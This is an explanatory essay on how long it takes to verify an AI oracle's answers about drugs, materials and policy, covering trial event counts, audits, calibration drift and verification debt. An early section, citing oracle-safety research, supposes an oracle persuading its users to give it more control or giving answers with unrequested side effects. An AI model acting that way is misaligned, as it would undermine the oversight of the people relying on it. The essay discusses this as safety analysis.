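# AI answers whose correctness shows only after years

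## Oracles, checkable answers and the time to a verdict

An oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, and researchers have regularly proposed the design as a way to get useful work out of a very capable system without letting it act freely. Users could confirm some of an oracle's answers within a day. Other answers, such as a drug for a slowly progressing disease or a material for a building meant to stand for decades, can be confirmed or refuted only through long trials or long use, and people will often want to act on them before then.

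Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The danger lies in its answers, which are its only way of affecting anything. An oracle might persuade its users to give it more control, give an answer with side effects that nobody asked for, or simply be wrong. Designers want answers that people can check because an independent check before anyone acts helps in all of these cases, since the checker can find out that an answer is bad without knowing why.

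Some current designs try to remove the motive to deceive. One is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as a system that explains observations and answers questions with explicit uncertainty, and does not pursue goals in the world. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, reports a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to make such a system dangerous. Part of the argument is that training never rewards the system for what happens in the world after its answers. Even if all of this holds, an honest predictor can still be wrong about a molecule, and its users would find out no sooner than the users of any other oracle.

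### Which questions to ask

*Thinking inside the box* advises people to prefer questions whose answers they can check independently and whose solutions they can reverse if things go badly. Its sample questions include a cure for cancer and the effect of a tax rise over ten years. Both answers can be checked in principle, but the checks take years. Doctors can give the cure to some patients and compare them with others. Economists would have to wait ten years and then separate the effect of the tax from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

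Reversal is similarly limited, because it doesn't undo what has already happened. A legislature can repeal a tax within a year, but it cannot rerun the years in which the tax applied, and a regulator that withdraws a drug cannot take back the doses patients have already swallowed. The two halves of the advice can also conflict. If a government repeals the tax after two years, nobody will learn what ten years of it would have done.

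An oracle that answered only quickly checkable questions would still plausibly be safer, but it could not answer many of the questions in medicine, engineering and policy, where people would most like its help.

### Verdict and verification latency

A verdict is evidence from the world strong enough to settle, at a stated confidence, whether an answer was right. Verification latency is the time from receiving an answer to reaching its verdict. It is separate from the time the oracle takes to answer, which may be seconds.

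Three imagined answers show how far latencies can stretch:

- **A drug.** The oracle names a molecule that should slow a chronic disease. The trial that can settle the matter takes ten years.
- **A building material.** The oracle gives a recipe for a structural material with a service life of sixty years. A collapse in year fifty would count as a wrong answer.
- **A housing policy.** The oracle recommends helping families with young children to move to different neighbourhoods, so that the children earn more as adults. A child who moves at five turns thirty a quarter of a century later.

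### Difficulty, cost and duration

When people call an answer "hard to verify", they may mean any of three things. The difficulty of a check is the skill and reasoning needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one once the evidence is in hand. Its cost is the money, labour and equipment it uses. Its duration is the time until the evidence is complete. These often rise together, which is probably why people confuse them, but one can be high while another is low.

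| Answer | Difficulty of the check | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in a formal language | Low: a checker applies fixed rules | Negligible | Often immediate |
| Computer program | Low for a list of tests, high for "no input ever breaks it" | Low | Usually minutes or hours |
| Drug | High: the effect has to stand out from chance | High | Ten years |
| Building material | Low: engineers look for cracks and decay | Low | Sixty years |
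| Housing policy | High: many other things shape earnings | Moderate | About twenty-five years |

The material is the clearest case where the wait is the only obstacle to checking the answer. Any competent inspector can see at little cost whether the structure has held, but only sixty years from now.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, observe that AI-assisted discovery has moved fastest where checks are cheap, formal and automated, as in code and mathematics. In those fields, a system can generate and test candidates many times over. A drug candidate may need years of clinical work, and a new material needs stress testing and scaling-up before anyone knows its worth. Cao and Yang group delay with expense and contrast both with the deeper problem of concepts so new that no standard for judging them exists yet. Drug candidates don't have that problem, since everyone knows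 what success would look like. But delay and expense should be considered separately, because a larger budget can cover the expense and still may not shorten the delay. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, does separate them, describing biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partially informative.

Proofs can be harder to check than the table suggests. A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks each step of a proof mechanically, can confirm that the proof establishes the statement as someone encoded it. People still have to judge whether that statement matches the problem they cared about. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians were still working through that long manuscript when OpenAI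 released more than 700 others, covering 372 families of problems and at different stages of checking. OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them.

Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for checking that remains undone when people build on a result. In mathematics, more readers can finish this checking faster. Extra programmers and computing power also help with checking programs, although showing that a program has no flaws is much harder than confirming a reported one, because no list of tests covers every input. But extra engineers can't shorten the wait to see how a material holds up in a building's sixtieth year. They might, however, find another way to judge the material.

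### Confidence, and why good answers can wait longest

A drug trial can pass a useless drug by luck or fail a good one, so its verdict comes in degrees. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery through AI, describes a check by two rates: *r*, the rate at which it accepts correct candidates, and *δ*, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If a share *p* of all candidates works, the chance that a candidate works, given that it passed, follows from Bayes' rule:

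P(works | pass) = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*δ*)

For a proof checker, *δ* is zero, at least relative to the formal statement, so the formula gives 1 whatever *p* is, and a single pass is conclusive. Laboratory tests of molecules can have *r* below one and *δ* above zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 molecules like the ten-year drug work, and that the trial passes 90 per cent of the drugs that work and 2.5 per cent of those that do not. Then 18 working drugs and 2 that do not work will pass, so a drug that passes has a 90 per cent chance of working. Users who insist on 99 per cent will need a second trial. If the second trial has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, a drug that passes both has about a 99.7 per cent chance of working. Running the trials one after the other doubles the latency to twenty years, while running them side by side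 keeps it at ten but roughly doubles the cost. A latency figure is therefore the time needed to reach a given level of confidence.

Good and bad answers may also take different lengths of time to reach a verdict. Marrs, Hickey and Black, in *The Impact of Latency on Online Classification Learning with Concept Drift*, illustrate this with bank loans. A lender can learn of a default well before the loan ends, but must wait until the end of the term to know that a borrower has not defaulted. Similarly, a fatal side effect in year two can show that the drug is bad that same year. Suppose that 40 of the 80 bad drugs fail visibly by year five and that none of the 20 good ones does. Sixty drugs remain, all still without a verdict, and 20 of them are good, so the chance that any one of them is good has risen from 20 per cent to 33.

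Bad outcomes sometimes take longer to discover than good ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) includes a simulated stream of transactions in which the label "fraud" takes 60 steps to arrive and the label "not fraud" takes 5. Similarly, a drug whose harm appears only after nine years of use appears safe for most of that time.

### Where the term comes from

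Marrs and colleagues named verification latency in 2010, two years after Ludmila Kuncheva wrote of "label delay". Both studied data streams, in which a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) handles one case after another and learns the true class, or label, of each only later, if at all. For example, a bank's classifier accepts a card payment as legitimate, and the bank later discovers that it was fraudulent. Marrs and colleagues defined verification latency as the time between the classification and the discovery of the true class. They counted separately any further administrative delay before the label reaches the learning program.

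Their simulations suggest that late labels do little damage when the rule linking cases to classes never changes. Under those conditions, their learner came close to the best possible accuracy. When the rule changed suddenly and every label came 2,000 time steps late, accuracy stayed low for about 2,000 steps, because the labels still coming in described the old rule. The worst results came from two changes of rule combined with irregular delays, most of them fairly short and a few very long. Just after the second change, only 12 per cent of the labels in a batch reflected the new rule. Accuracy eventually settled at 54 per cent, when 77.9 per cent was possible. The housing policy carries a similar risk, because by the time the children's earnings are known, the labour market may have changed enough that the result is a poor guide to repeating the policy.

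Latency also depends on the source of the true answer, which Marrs and colleagues call the "oracle", whether it is an expert or nature. They consider a medical system meant to imitate an expert's diagnoses. Its latency is zero because the expert's opinion comes with the case, and it does not matter if the expert later proves mistaken. If the system is meant to name the disease the patient really has, the latency runs from the first record of the symptoms to the correct diagnosis. Anyone grading an AI's drug answer must likewise choose between expert opinion and the real outcome. A panel of pharmacologists could approve the molecule this week, but they would be predicting whether it works.

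Some labels never arrive. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment does not find out whether it was fraudulent, and Marrs and colleagues treat the latency in such cases as infinite. The same happens with an oracle's rejected answers. If no company develops a molecule the oracle proposed, nobody learns whether it would have worked. Where people audit only a random sample of answers, the rest may also go without a verdict.

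Later work sorted these cases by the length of the delay. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines the delay as *d* = *t*_Y − *t*_X, the arrival time of the label minus that of the case. It distinguishes immediate labels (*d* = 0), delayed labels (*d* > 0) and labels that never arrive. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) calls these null, intermediate and extreme latency, and describes the intermediate case as common in practice but little studied.

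*Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms* (Umer and Polikar, 2020) compares algorithms designed for extreme verification latency, in which the learner receives a few labelled examples at the start and then none. Several of the algorithms group new cases into clusters and give each cluster the label of the nearest old one, assuming that classes drift only a little between batches. If that assumption fails, a cluster can take the wrong label, and no true label will arrive to correct it.

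On this scale, the ten-year drug and the sixty-year material both have intermediate latency. But most of the engineers who chose the material will have retired or died before the result is known, so for them the latency is effectively infinite.

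## What sets the length of the wait

The ten years between the oracle's drug answer and its verdict consist of several shorter waits, and money shortens some of them much more than others. First, chemists have to make the molecule in quantity, toxicologists have to test it in animals, and doctors have to find a dose that people can tolerate. The biological process then takes time. In a slowly progressing disease, patients may take the drug for a year or more before they are any better off than untreated patients. If the drug is meant to prevent heart attacks, the trial also has to run until enough patients have had one to distinguish the drug's effect from chance. Finally, statisticians analyze the data and a regulator decides whether the result is good enough to approve the drug.

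Some of this work can overlap. A company can build a factory while doctors look for the right dose, enrol patients at fifty hospitals at once, and draft most of its application to the regulator before the trial ends. But doctors can't set the dose for a large trial until they have found it in small trials, and statisticians can't finish the analysis until the last patients have been in the trial long enough.

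For the building material, almost the whole wait comes from the aging process itself, and engineers could shorten it only by finding a way to age the material faster. The housing policy is similar, because researchers have to wait for the children to grow up. Moving more families would make the estimate of the effect more precise but wouldn't shorten that wait.

### Counting events

Many trials in chronic disease are event-driven, meaning they run until a planned number of patients have had the event the drug is meant to prevent. Researchers express the drug's effect as a hazard ratio, the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated ones. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means the drug cuts the rate by a fifth.

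The number of events needed follows from the uncertainty in that ratio. With two groups of equal size and *E* events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated hazard ratio is about 2/√*E*. Researchers usually call a result significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from no effect, a bar that a useless drug clears only 5 per cent of the time, half of it in the drug's favour. To give a working drug an 80 per cent chance of clearing the bar (80 per cent "power"), its true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out. Solving for *E* gives:

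*E* = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 630

The number of patients and the length of the trial matter only because they produce events, and neither appears in the formula. If 5,000 patients take part and 3 per cent of them have an event each year, the trial collects 150 events a year and reaches 630 in about 4.2 years. (The true figure is nearer 4.5, because patients who have had their event no longer count towards the total.) With 10,000 patients, the 4.2 years halves to 2.1.

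The size of the effect matters even more, because the formula squares it. A trial of a drug that halved the rate of events would need only about 65 events, which would occur among the 5,000 patients in five months. If the drug cut the rate by a tenth, the trial would need about 2,800 events, which would take roughly 19 years even by the simple calculation.

All of this assumes that the drug works from the first day. Suppose it does nothing for four years, then cuts the event rate by a fifth. In those four years the 5,000 patients will have 600 events, which can't show the drug's benefit. If the researchers stop at 630 events as planned, only 30 will come from the period when the drug works, and the researchers will probably conclude that it is useless. Doubling the number of patients makes this mistake more certain, because the trial then ends after 2.1 years, before the drug has any effect.

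Researchers who know about the delay can count only the later events. They then need about 8.2 years with 5,000 patients and 6.1 years with 10,000, so doubling the number of patients shortens the wait by about a quarter instead of half. Adding more patients can't bring the wait below four years.

The ten-year drug could have a milder version of this problem. The trial imagined for it in the previous section passes 90 per cent of working drugs, which raises the requirement from 630 events to about 840, or 5.6 years with 5,000 patients. Assume also that the drug needs a year to take effect. One plausible breakdown of the ten years is then:

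| Part of the wait | Years with 5,000 patients | Years with 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Process, before the drug takes effect | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Build-up of 840 events | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Analysis and approval | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 7.2 |

Adding more patients would bring the total closer to 4.4 years but never below it. The table understates the larger trial's total, because it leaves out the time doctors would need to find another 5,000 patients.

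### What faster discovery can save

Verification latency excludes the time that people or machines spend finding the molecule, but patients wait through that too. Suppose that discovery takes four years without AI and that verifying the molecule takes ten more. If AI cut discovery to a year and a half, the total would fall from 14 years to 11.5, a saving of 18 per cent. Instant discovery would save 29 per cent, the most that any improvement in discovery could achieve.

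These discovery times are realistic. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) puts the time from choosing a biological target to naming a drug candidate at 13 to 18 months with AI, against three to four years by traditional methods. CNA's *Takeda deepens AI drug discovery push with $1.7 billion Iambic deal* gives around six years for traditional discovery up to the start of human trials, while the company Iambic claims to need less than two. If another ten years followed the start of trials, Iambic's method would shorten the total by a quarter.

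The calculation covers one drug that works, and most don't. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces estimates from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of how many drugs get through each of the three phases of human trials. About 70 per cent get through Phase 1, which tests safety and dose. About 33 per cent of those get through Phase 2, which looks for signs of benefit, and 25 to 30 per cent of those get through Phase 3, the large comparative trials. At these rates, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three phases.

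A company that tested its candidates one after another could therefore spend decades on failures. If it tested 32 at once, each with an independent 7 per cent chance of success, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Fast discovery with AI may therefore help more by supplying many candidates at once than by making any single drug available sooner. Someone would still have to pay for 32 sets of trials and find patients for them.

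Better drug candidates would also help shorten the wait, but there is little evidence that AI produces them. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than traditional ones in Phase 1, but that the advantage may not last into later trials. Singh finds no demonstrable improvement on the industry's clinical failure rate of about 90 per cent.

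### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) credits the company's AI with choosing the target, a protein called TNIK, and designing the molecule that blocks it. According to Singh, the drug candidate was ready 18 months after the target was chosen.

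Progress since then has been much slower. In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and the results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. On average, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the researchers split the patients among four groups and lung function was not the trial's main measure. Insilico announced the start of Phase 3 in July 2026, about a year after publication, and the first patient received a dose that September.

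Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the new trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks each. Its lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects three to four years from the start of Phase 3 to approval "under favorable conditions". According to AIAIAI.FYI, the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. If that estimate holds, approval cannot come within three years, and approval within four would leave less than a year for analysis and review.

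Those dates also suggest that enrolment could take twice as long as treatment. If results come 37 months after the first dose and the last patient needs 12 months of treatment, up to 25 months remain for enrolment. At that pace, each centre would enrol about one patient every four months. Adding hospitals could shorten enrolment, but not the 52 weeks of treatment.

The trial measures the yearly decline in lung capacity because waiting for deaths would take even longer. Every patient provides data on this early indicator, so 320 patients may be enough. If the treatment were approved on that basis, it would still be unknown how much longer it helps patients live.

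Rentosertib's history fits the 18 per cent estimate fairly well. The drug already existed in February 2023, when the FDA gave it orphan designation, a status for treatments of rare diseases. Even if approval came as early as October 2029, it would come more than six and a half years later. Cutting discovery from three to four years to 18 months would then shorten the total time from the start of discovery to approval by 16 to 23 per cent. The real percentage is probably lower, because the candidate was ready some time before the designation and approval is likely to come later than the results.

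### Zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

Zasocitinib, a pill for the chronic skin disease plaque psoriasis, is closer to approval. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive inflammation. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020. Takeda, a Japanese drugmaker, bought it for $4 billion in December 2022, after Nimbus declared success in Phase 2, as BioPharma Dive reported. Three years later, Takeda announced that two Phase 3 trials had succeeded. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) covers the fuller results that followed in March. The FDA accepted the application in September 2026, and Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027. European regulators are also reviewing the drug.

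Psoriasis treatments can be judged quickly because doctors can see whether the skin has cleared. In the smaller trial, 71 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 per cent on placebo. With a difference that large, perhaps a dozen patients in each group would have been enough to show that the drug worked. Takeda enrolled 693 in that trial and 1,108 in the other, presumably in large part to look for side effects and compare zasocitinib with an existing drug.

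Sixteen weeks is about 7 per cent of the time between the sale to Takeda and the expected FDA decision. Most of the rest went on setting up the trials, finding patients, analysing the results and getting them reviewed. Even when patients respond quickly to a drug, as with zasocitinib, the verdict can still take years, at least under the present system.

People disagree about whether AI discovered this drug. BioSpace's headline, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, credits AI with the design, and Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* also presents the design as AI-driven. Nimbus is more cautious. According to AIAIAI.FYI, its research president, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

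The disagreement is partly about methods. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using a combination of machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates how a molecule should fit its target. Drug researchers also already knew about TYK2, and another company won approval in 2022 for a psoriasis drug aimed at it. For rentosertib, Insilico says AI helped find both the target and the molecule. There is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do before a drug counts as "AI-discovered". Under a strict definition, zasocitinib is weak evidence of how much time AI can save in discovery, but its years in trials still show how long that stage can take.

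Neither drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, and nor did any other that AI had discovered or designed.

### How far AI could shorten the rest

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He accepted that cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and that a project such as curing a cancer may have a minimum length that more intelligence cannot reduce. But he argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect their effects. Drugs that work very well get through faster, he wrote, citing the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised in about nine months. He thought the forecast was achievable if each drug took about a year and many went through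 at once.

The event formula supports the part of his account about effect size, since detecting a halving of the event rate takes about a tenth as many events as detecting a cut of a fifth. Zasocitinib is harder to fit into his account. Its effect was very large, yet the drug will have taken more than four years to get from success in Phase 2 to a decision. The vaccine trials were unusual because infections were so common that events built up within months, and because governments paid for factories before the results were in. A drug for a slow, uncommon disease would have neither advantage.

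Singh is more pessimistic and writes that AI cannot bypass the limits that biology, enrolment and regulation place on trials, review and manufacturing. That seems too strong, because only the biology is fixed. AI could help researchers identify patients at higher risk. If 6 per cent of the patients had an event each year instead of 3, the 630 events would occur in half the time, although the result might not apply to people at lower risk. AI can also speed up some of the measuring. In December 2025 the FDA qualified an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials.

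Regulators can shorten their review. Zasocitinib has Priority Review, under which the FDA aims to decide in six months instead of the usual ten. For a drug with a ten-year wait, those four months are about 3 per cent of the total. Starting trials sooner or enrolling participants faster could save far more time.

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange published in April 2025, addresses the related question of whether AI systems can become good at real-world tasks without long experience of them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that much of the learning has to happen inside real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences, and that this limits the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks practice on games, code and simulations might carry over, so that a system with enough of it might need thousands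 of real examples instead of millions. Narayanan agrees that such transfer, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view.

Their disagreement bears on drug trials, though they were not discussing them. If Cotra is right, an oracle might learn to propose good drugs from relatively few past trials, and fewer of its candidates would fail. Doctors would still have to wait for the trial of each new drug. A convincing simulation of the human body could remove some of that wait, but people would first need reason to trust its predictions of slow effects. They could test it on old drugs whose long-term results they already know, provided those results had not been used to build it. Such a test would offer the least reassurance about a drug that works by a new mechanism, as rentosertib does.

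### Verdicts that never arrive

Sometimes acting on an answer prevents the evidence that would have tested it. Suppose an AI predicts that a bridge will collapse within ten years, and the owner strengthens it. If the bridge is still standing ten years later, the prediction may have been right and the repair may have saved the bridge, or the bridge may never have been in danger. Waiting longer will not show which is true, because nobody can observe the same bridge without the repair.

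People can partly check the answer in other ways. Engineers could examine the parts they removed to see whether those parts were as weak as predicted. If the oracle had flagged hundreds of bridges, the owners could in principle leave a random sample unrepaired and count the collapses, but no responsible owner would do that with bridges in use. Drug researchers can run this kind of comparison because they do not yet know whether the untreated patients are worse off.

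Once researchers know whether a drug works, the comparison with placebo often ends. Patients who finished the two main zasocitinib trials could join a further study in which everyone takes the drug for up to 156 weeks. This is fair to the patients who started on placebo and gives Takeda several years of safety data. But if an uncommon illness appears in the third year, researchers will have no untreated group from the same trial to show how often it would have appeared without the drug.

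A prediction can also cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. If an AI says that a patient will not survive and the doctors stop treatment, the patient's death makes the answer look correct. But the patient might have survived with treatment, so the death doesn't show whether the prediction was good or harmful.

Other tests end early for financial reasons. Singh describes AI drug companies that dropped clinical programmes in 2025 and several well-funded ones that closed or sought to leave the stock market. People who later count an AI system's successes and failures may wrongly record a drug abandoned for lack of funds as one that did not work.

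## What the wait costs the people who ask

If an AI proposes a drug that works, waiting ten years to confirm it delays the good the drug would do. The wait also leaves people with many answers they can neither trust nor dismiss, and with no track record for judging the AI's next answer. It also gives them a reason to pursue questions whose answers can be checked sooner, even if slower ones matter more.

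### Discounting a late benefit

Economists compare benefits at different dates by discounting, which takes a fixed percentage off a benefit for each year of waiting. At a rate *r*, a benefit worth *V* in *t* years is worth *V*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. A benefit ten years away keeps 39 per cent of its value at a rate of 10 per cent and 74 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent. Governments often use lower rates than companies do.

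On the figures assumed earlier, the oracle's drug has an 18 per cent chance of working and passing its trial. Suppose a drug that does both is worth $10 billion on the day it is approved. Discounted at 10 per cent a year over a ten-year wait, the oracle's answer is worth about $690 million today, before trial costs. With a fifteen-year wait, it would be worth about $430 million. A company facing trial costs of $500 million in today's money would test the drug if the wait were ten years and drop it if the wait were fifteen, although the drug's chance of success is the same.

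The wait harms patients at any discount rate. If the drug would save 10,000 life-years for every year on the market, a ten-year wait means 100,000 life-years lost. Not all of this loss is avoidable, because testing protects patients from the four in five candidates that do not work.

The best-known estimate of what time costs drug companies comes from Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*. They took spending data on 106 drugs from ten companies and spread the cost of the failures over the successes, which came to about $1.4 billion per approved drug, in 2013 dollars. They then added the return investors gave up while their money was tied up, at 10.5 per cent a year, which brought the total to nearly $2.6 billion. Time therefore made up about 45 per cent of the estimated cost.

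Those totals imply that the average dollar was spent about six years before approval. With the same timing and a rate of 5 per cent, the cost of time would fall from $1.2 billion to about $0.5 billion, roughly a quarter of the new, lower total.

Besides disputing the rate, critics have pointed out that the companies supplied their figures in confidence, so outsiders can't check them, and that the research centre behind the study receives some of its money from the drug industry. Jerry Avorn, a physician at Harvard, also complained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that the estimate left out public subsidies such as tax credits. Vinay Prasad and Sham Mailankody (2017) instead used public filings from ten companies that had each won approval for a first cancer drug. They found a median cost of $648 million, or $757 million with a 7 per cent annual charge for time. Time added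 17 per cent to the spending in their estimate, compared with 83 per cent in the earlier one. Their sample was small and included only companies that had succeeded, so their estimate probably understates the cost of failures. It seems safe to conclude that time adds to the cost of drug development, but not that it accounts for nearly half.

Even the length of the wait can be hard to measure. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* treats the time between spending and health gain as an important influence on the rate of return. But research spending is spread over years, often with the largest trials last, and patients benefit gradually as doctors adopt a treatment.

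### Two thousand open answers

Suppose people ask the oracle for 200 drugs a year and test them all. Little's law, a result about queues that John Little proved in 1961, gives the average number of items in a system as their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays:

*L* = *λW* = 200 × 10 = 2,000

The backlog takes ten years to build up. After five years, all 1,000 answers are still waiting for a verdict, except those about drugs that fail visibly early. From year ten onwards, 200 answers get a verdict each year and 200 new ones replace them.

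If people ask more questions every year, the number of unconfirmed answers keeps growing and the share known to be right or wrong stays low. With growth of 20 per cent a year, only about 16 per cent of all answers ever given will be more than ten years old. If the number of answers doubles each year, the share is 0.1 per cent. A popular AI could therefore have given an enormous number of answers and still have almost no track record.

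An unverified answer does little damage while nobody relies on it. Celik and Al-Hashimi start counting verification debt only when someone builds on the answer. Suppose the oracle says its drug works by blocking a certain protein. In year two, five research groups start work on other drugs that block the same protein. If the protein turns out to play no part in the disease, all six drugs will fail, and the five groups may have spent eight years on theirs before the first trial produces results.

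This is what Celik and Al-Hashimi call a "tree", in which one unresolved claim can affect every claim that depends on it. Errors are harder to trace in a "mesh" of interdependent claims, where changing one assumption may force people to reconsider several others. In a "ring", claims support each other in a circle without independent evidence. Several AI agents that rely on the same sources can produce a ring, so five more oracles naming the same protein might add very little evidence.

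A plan that depends on many answers is fragile even when most of them are right. If each answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers in a ten-answer plan are right is only about 60 per cent.

To manage the debt, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that researchers keep a map of their claims, showing where each came from, who has checked it and what depends on it. Before a consequential step, which they call a decision gate, a named person would have to either resolve the outstanding debt or explicitly accept it. In the protein example, the five groups would know from the map to reconsider their projects as soon as the first drug failed. A funder in year two could also see that all five projects depended on the same untested claim.

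The proposal works best for checks that an expert can finish in days or weeks. If a drug takes ten years to check, requiring the result before work can continue will hold up the work for ten years, so people who want to continue will have to accept the debt. By the time the result comes in, whoever accepted it may have moved on to other work. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that delay makes sources, assumptions and earlier decisions harder to reconstruct. Nobody has yet shown that their map improves research. They call for studies to compare it with ordinary AI-assisted work, and they warn that a polished diagram could lend authority to a weak argument.

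### An audit that takes thirty years

People often judge an adviser by how past advice turned out. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a strict form of this for oracles, checking about a thousand randomly chosen answers and rejecting everything if even one is wrong.

A clean result would still leave some room for error. If a share *e* of the oracle's answers is wrong, the chance that *n* random answers contain no mistake is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *e* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

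(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05, so *e* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

With a thousand correct answers, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3 per cent. If the same rate applied to the backlog of 2,000, the expected number of wrong answers would be at most six.

For mathematical proofs in a formal language, a computer might finish the audit in a day. For drugs with a ten-year latency, the timetable depends on how many trials can start each year. If the limit is 50, the last of the thousand trials starts in year 20 and reports in about year 30:

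| End of year | Verdicts so far | Upper bound on the error rate if every answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | None |
| 11 | 50 | 6% |
| 15 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Starting all thousand trials at once would cut the wait to ten years. At $500 million per trial, it would also cost $500 billion.

The strict rule has a more basic problem with drugs, because the trial in the running example fails 10 per cent of the drugs that work. Even an oracle that was always right would see about 100 of its thousand drugs fail, and the chance that all thousand would pass is less than one in 10⁴⁵. Auditors would have to tolerate some failures and compare their number with the number expected from the trial's errors. Even with perfect trials, an oracle that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in a thousand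 answers and losing everything under the rule.

An honest oracle would also rarely claim to be certain about a drug. It might give a molecule a 20 per cent chance of working, and it would be well calibrated if about 20 per cent of the molecules given that chance worked. Auditors would want to measure its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) shows that a more accurate system is harder to audit. If a system is wrong a share *ε* of the time, auditors need roughly 1/*ε* verdicts to detect a calibration error of that size. An error rate of 5 per cent requires about 20 verdicts, and a rate of 0.1 per cent about 1,000. At 50 verdicts a year, collecting 20 takes a few months and collecting 1,000 takes 20 years, on top of the first ten years with no verdicts.

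Wang also proves that, in the worst case, auditors learn nothing about calibration from a system's outputs alone. A well-calibrated oracle and an overconfident one could give the same answers with the same stated confidence, and auditors could tell them apart only by the outcomes. The proof also applies to a second AI that grades the first without knowing the outcomes. Such a grader might still do well in practice, but it can't be guaranteed to.

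### Why audits expire

Audits also go out of date. Wang supposes that auditors have measured a system's calibration error to within *δ*, and that the true error can drift by up to *λ* a month. After *δ*/*λ* months, the drift could be as large as the precision of the audit, and the result no longer holds. Wang calls this period the "verification half-life", though "expiry date" would be more accurate because nothing halves.

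For medical AI, Wang takes *δ* = 0.02 and *λ* = 0.01 a month, which gives a period of two months. The same method gives six months for content moderation, 15 days for autonomous driving and 17 hours for financial trading. Wang assumes these drift rates instead of measuring them, so the exact periods deserve little weight. The periods also concern calibration error, not the share of wrong answers that the 3/*n* bound limits.

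At the drift rate assumed for medicine, an audit would expire after about two months, while the first drug result would take ten years to arrive. For an audit to remain valid that long at the same precision, drift would have to be 60 times slower. Continuous auditing would need about 3,100 checked answers a month by Wang's formula, but the drug auditors get 50 a year.

An oracle's developer could prevent some of the drift by never changing the system. The thousand drug answers would then all come from one version, and users in year 30 would have a sound record for a system thirty years out of date. If the developer kept releasing better versions, the record would describe systems that nobody used any more. Even an unchanged system can drift in Wang's sense, because calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. A version that did well on common heart conditions could do badly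 if doctors started asking mainly about rare brain diseases.

### Cancer trials and the pull towards quick results

Drug companies already have to decide whether to develop drugs that may take years to prove effective. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) uses cancer drugs to examine whether the wait discourages them. A US cancer drug usually has to be shown to improve survival, so the length of its trial depends on how soon untreated patients would die. An earlier draft, *Do fixed patent terms distort innovation?* (2013), describes a drug trial in patients whose prostate cancer had spread beyond the prostate, where the median follow-up was only 12.8 months. In early-stage cancer, a survival benefit might take ten years or more to appear, according to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015).

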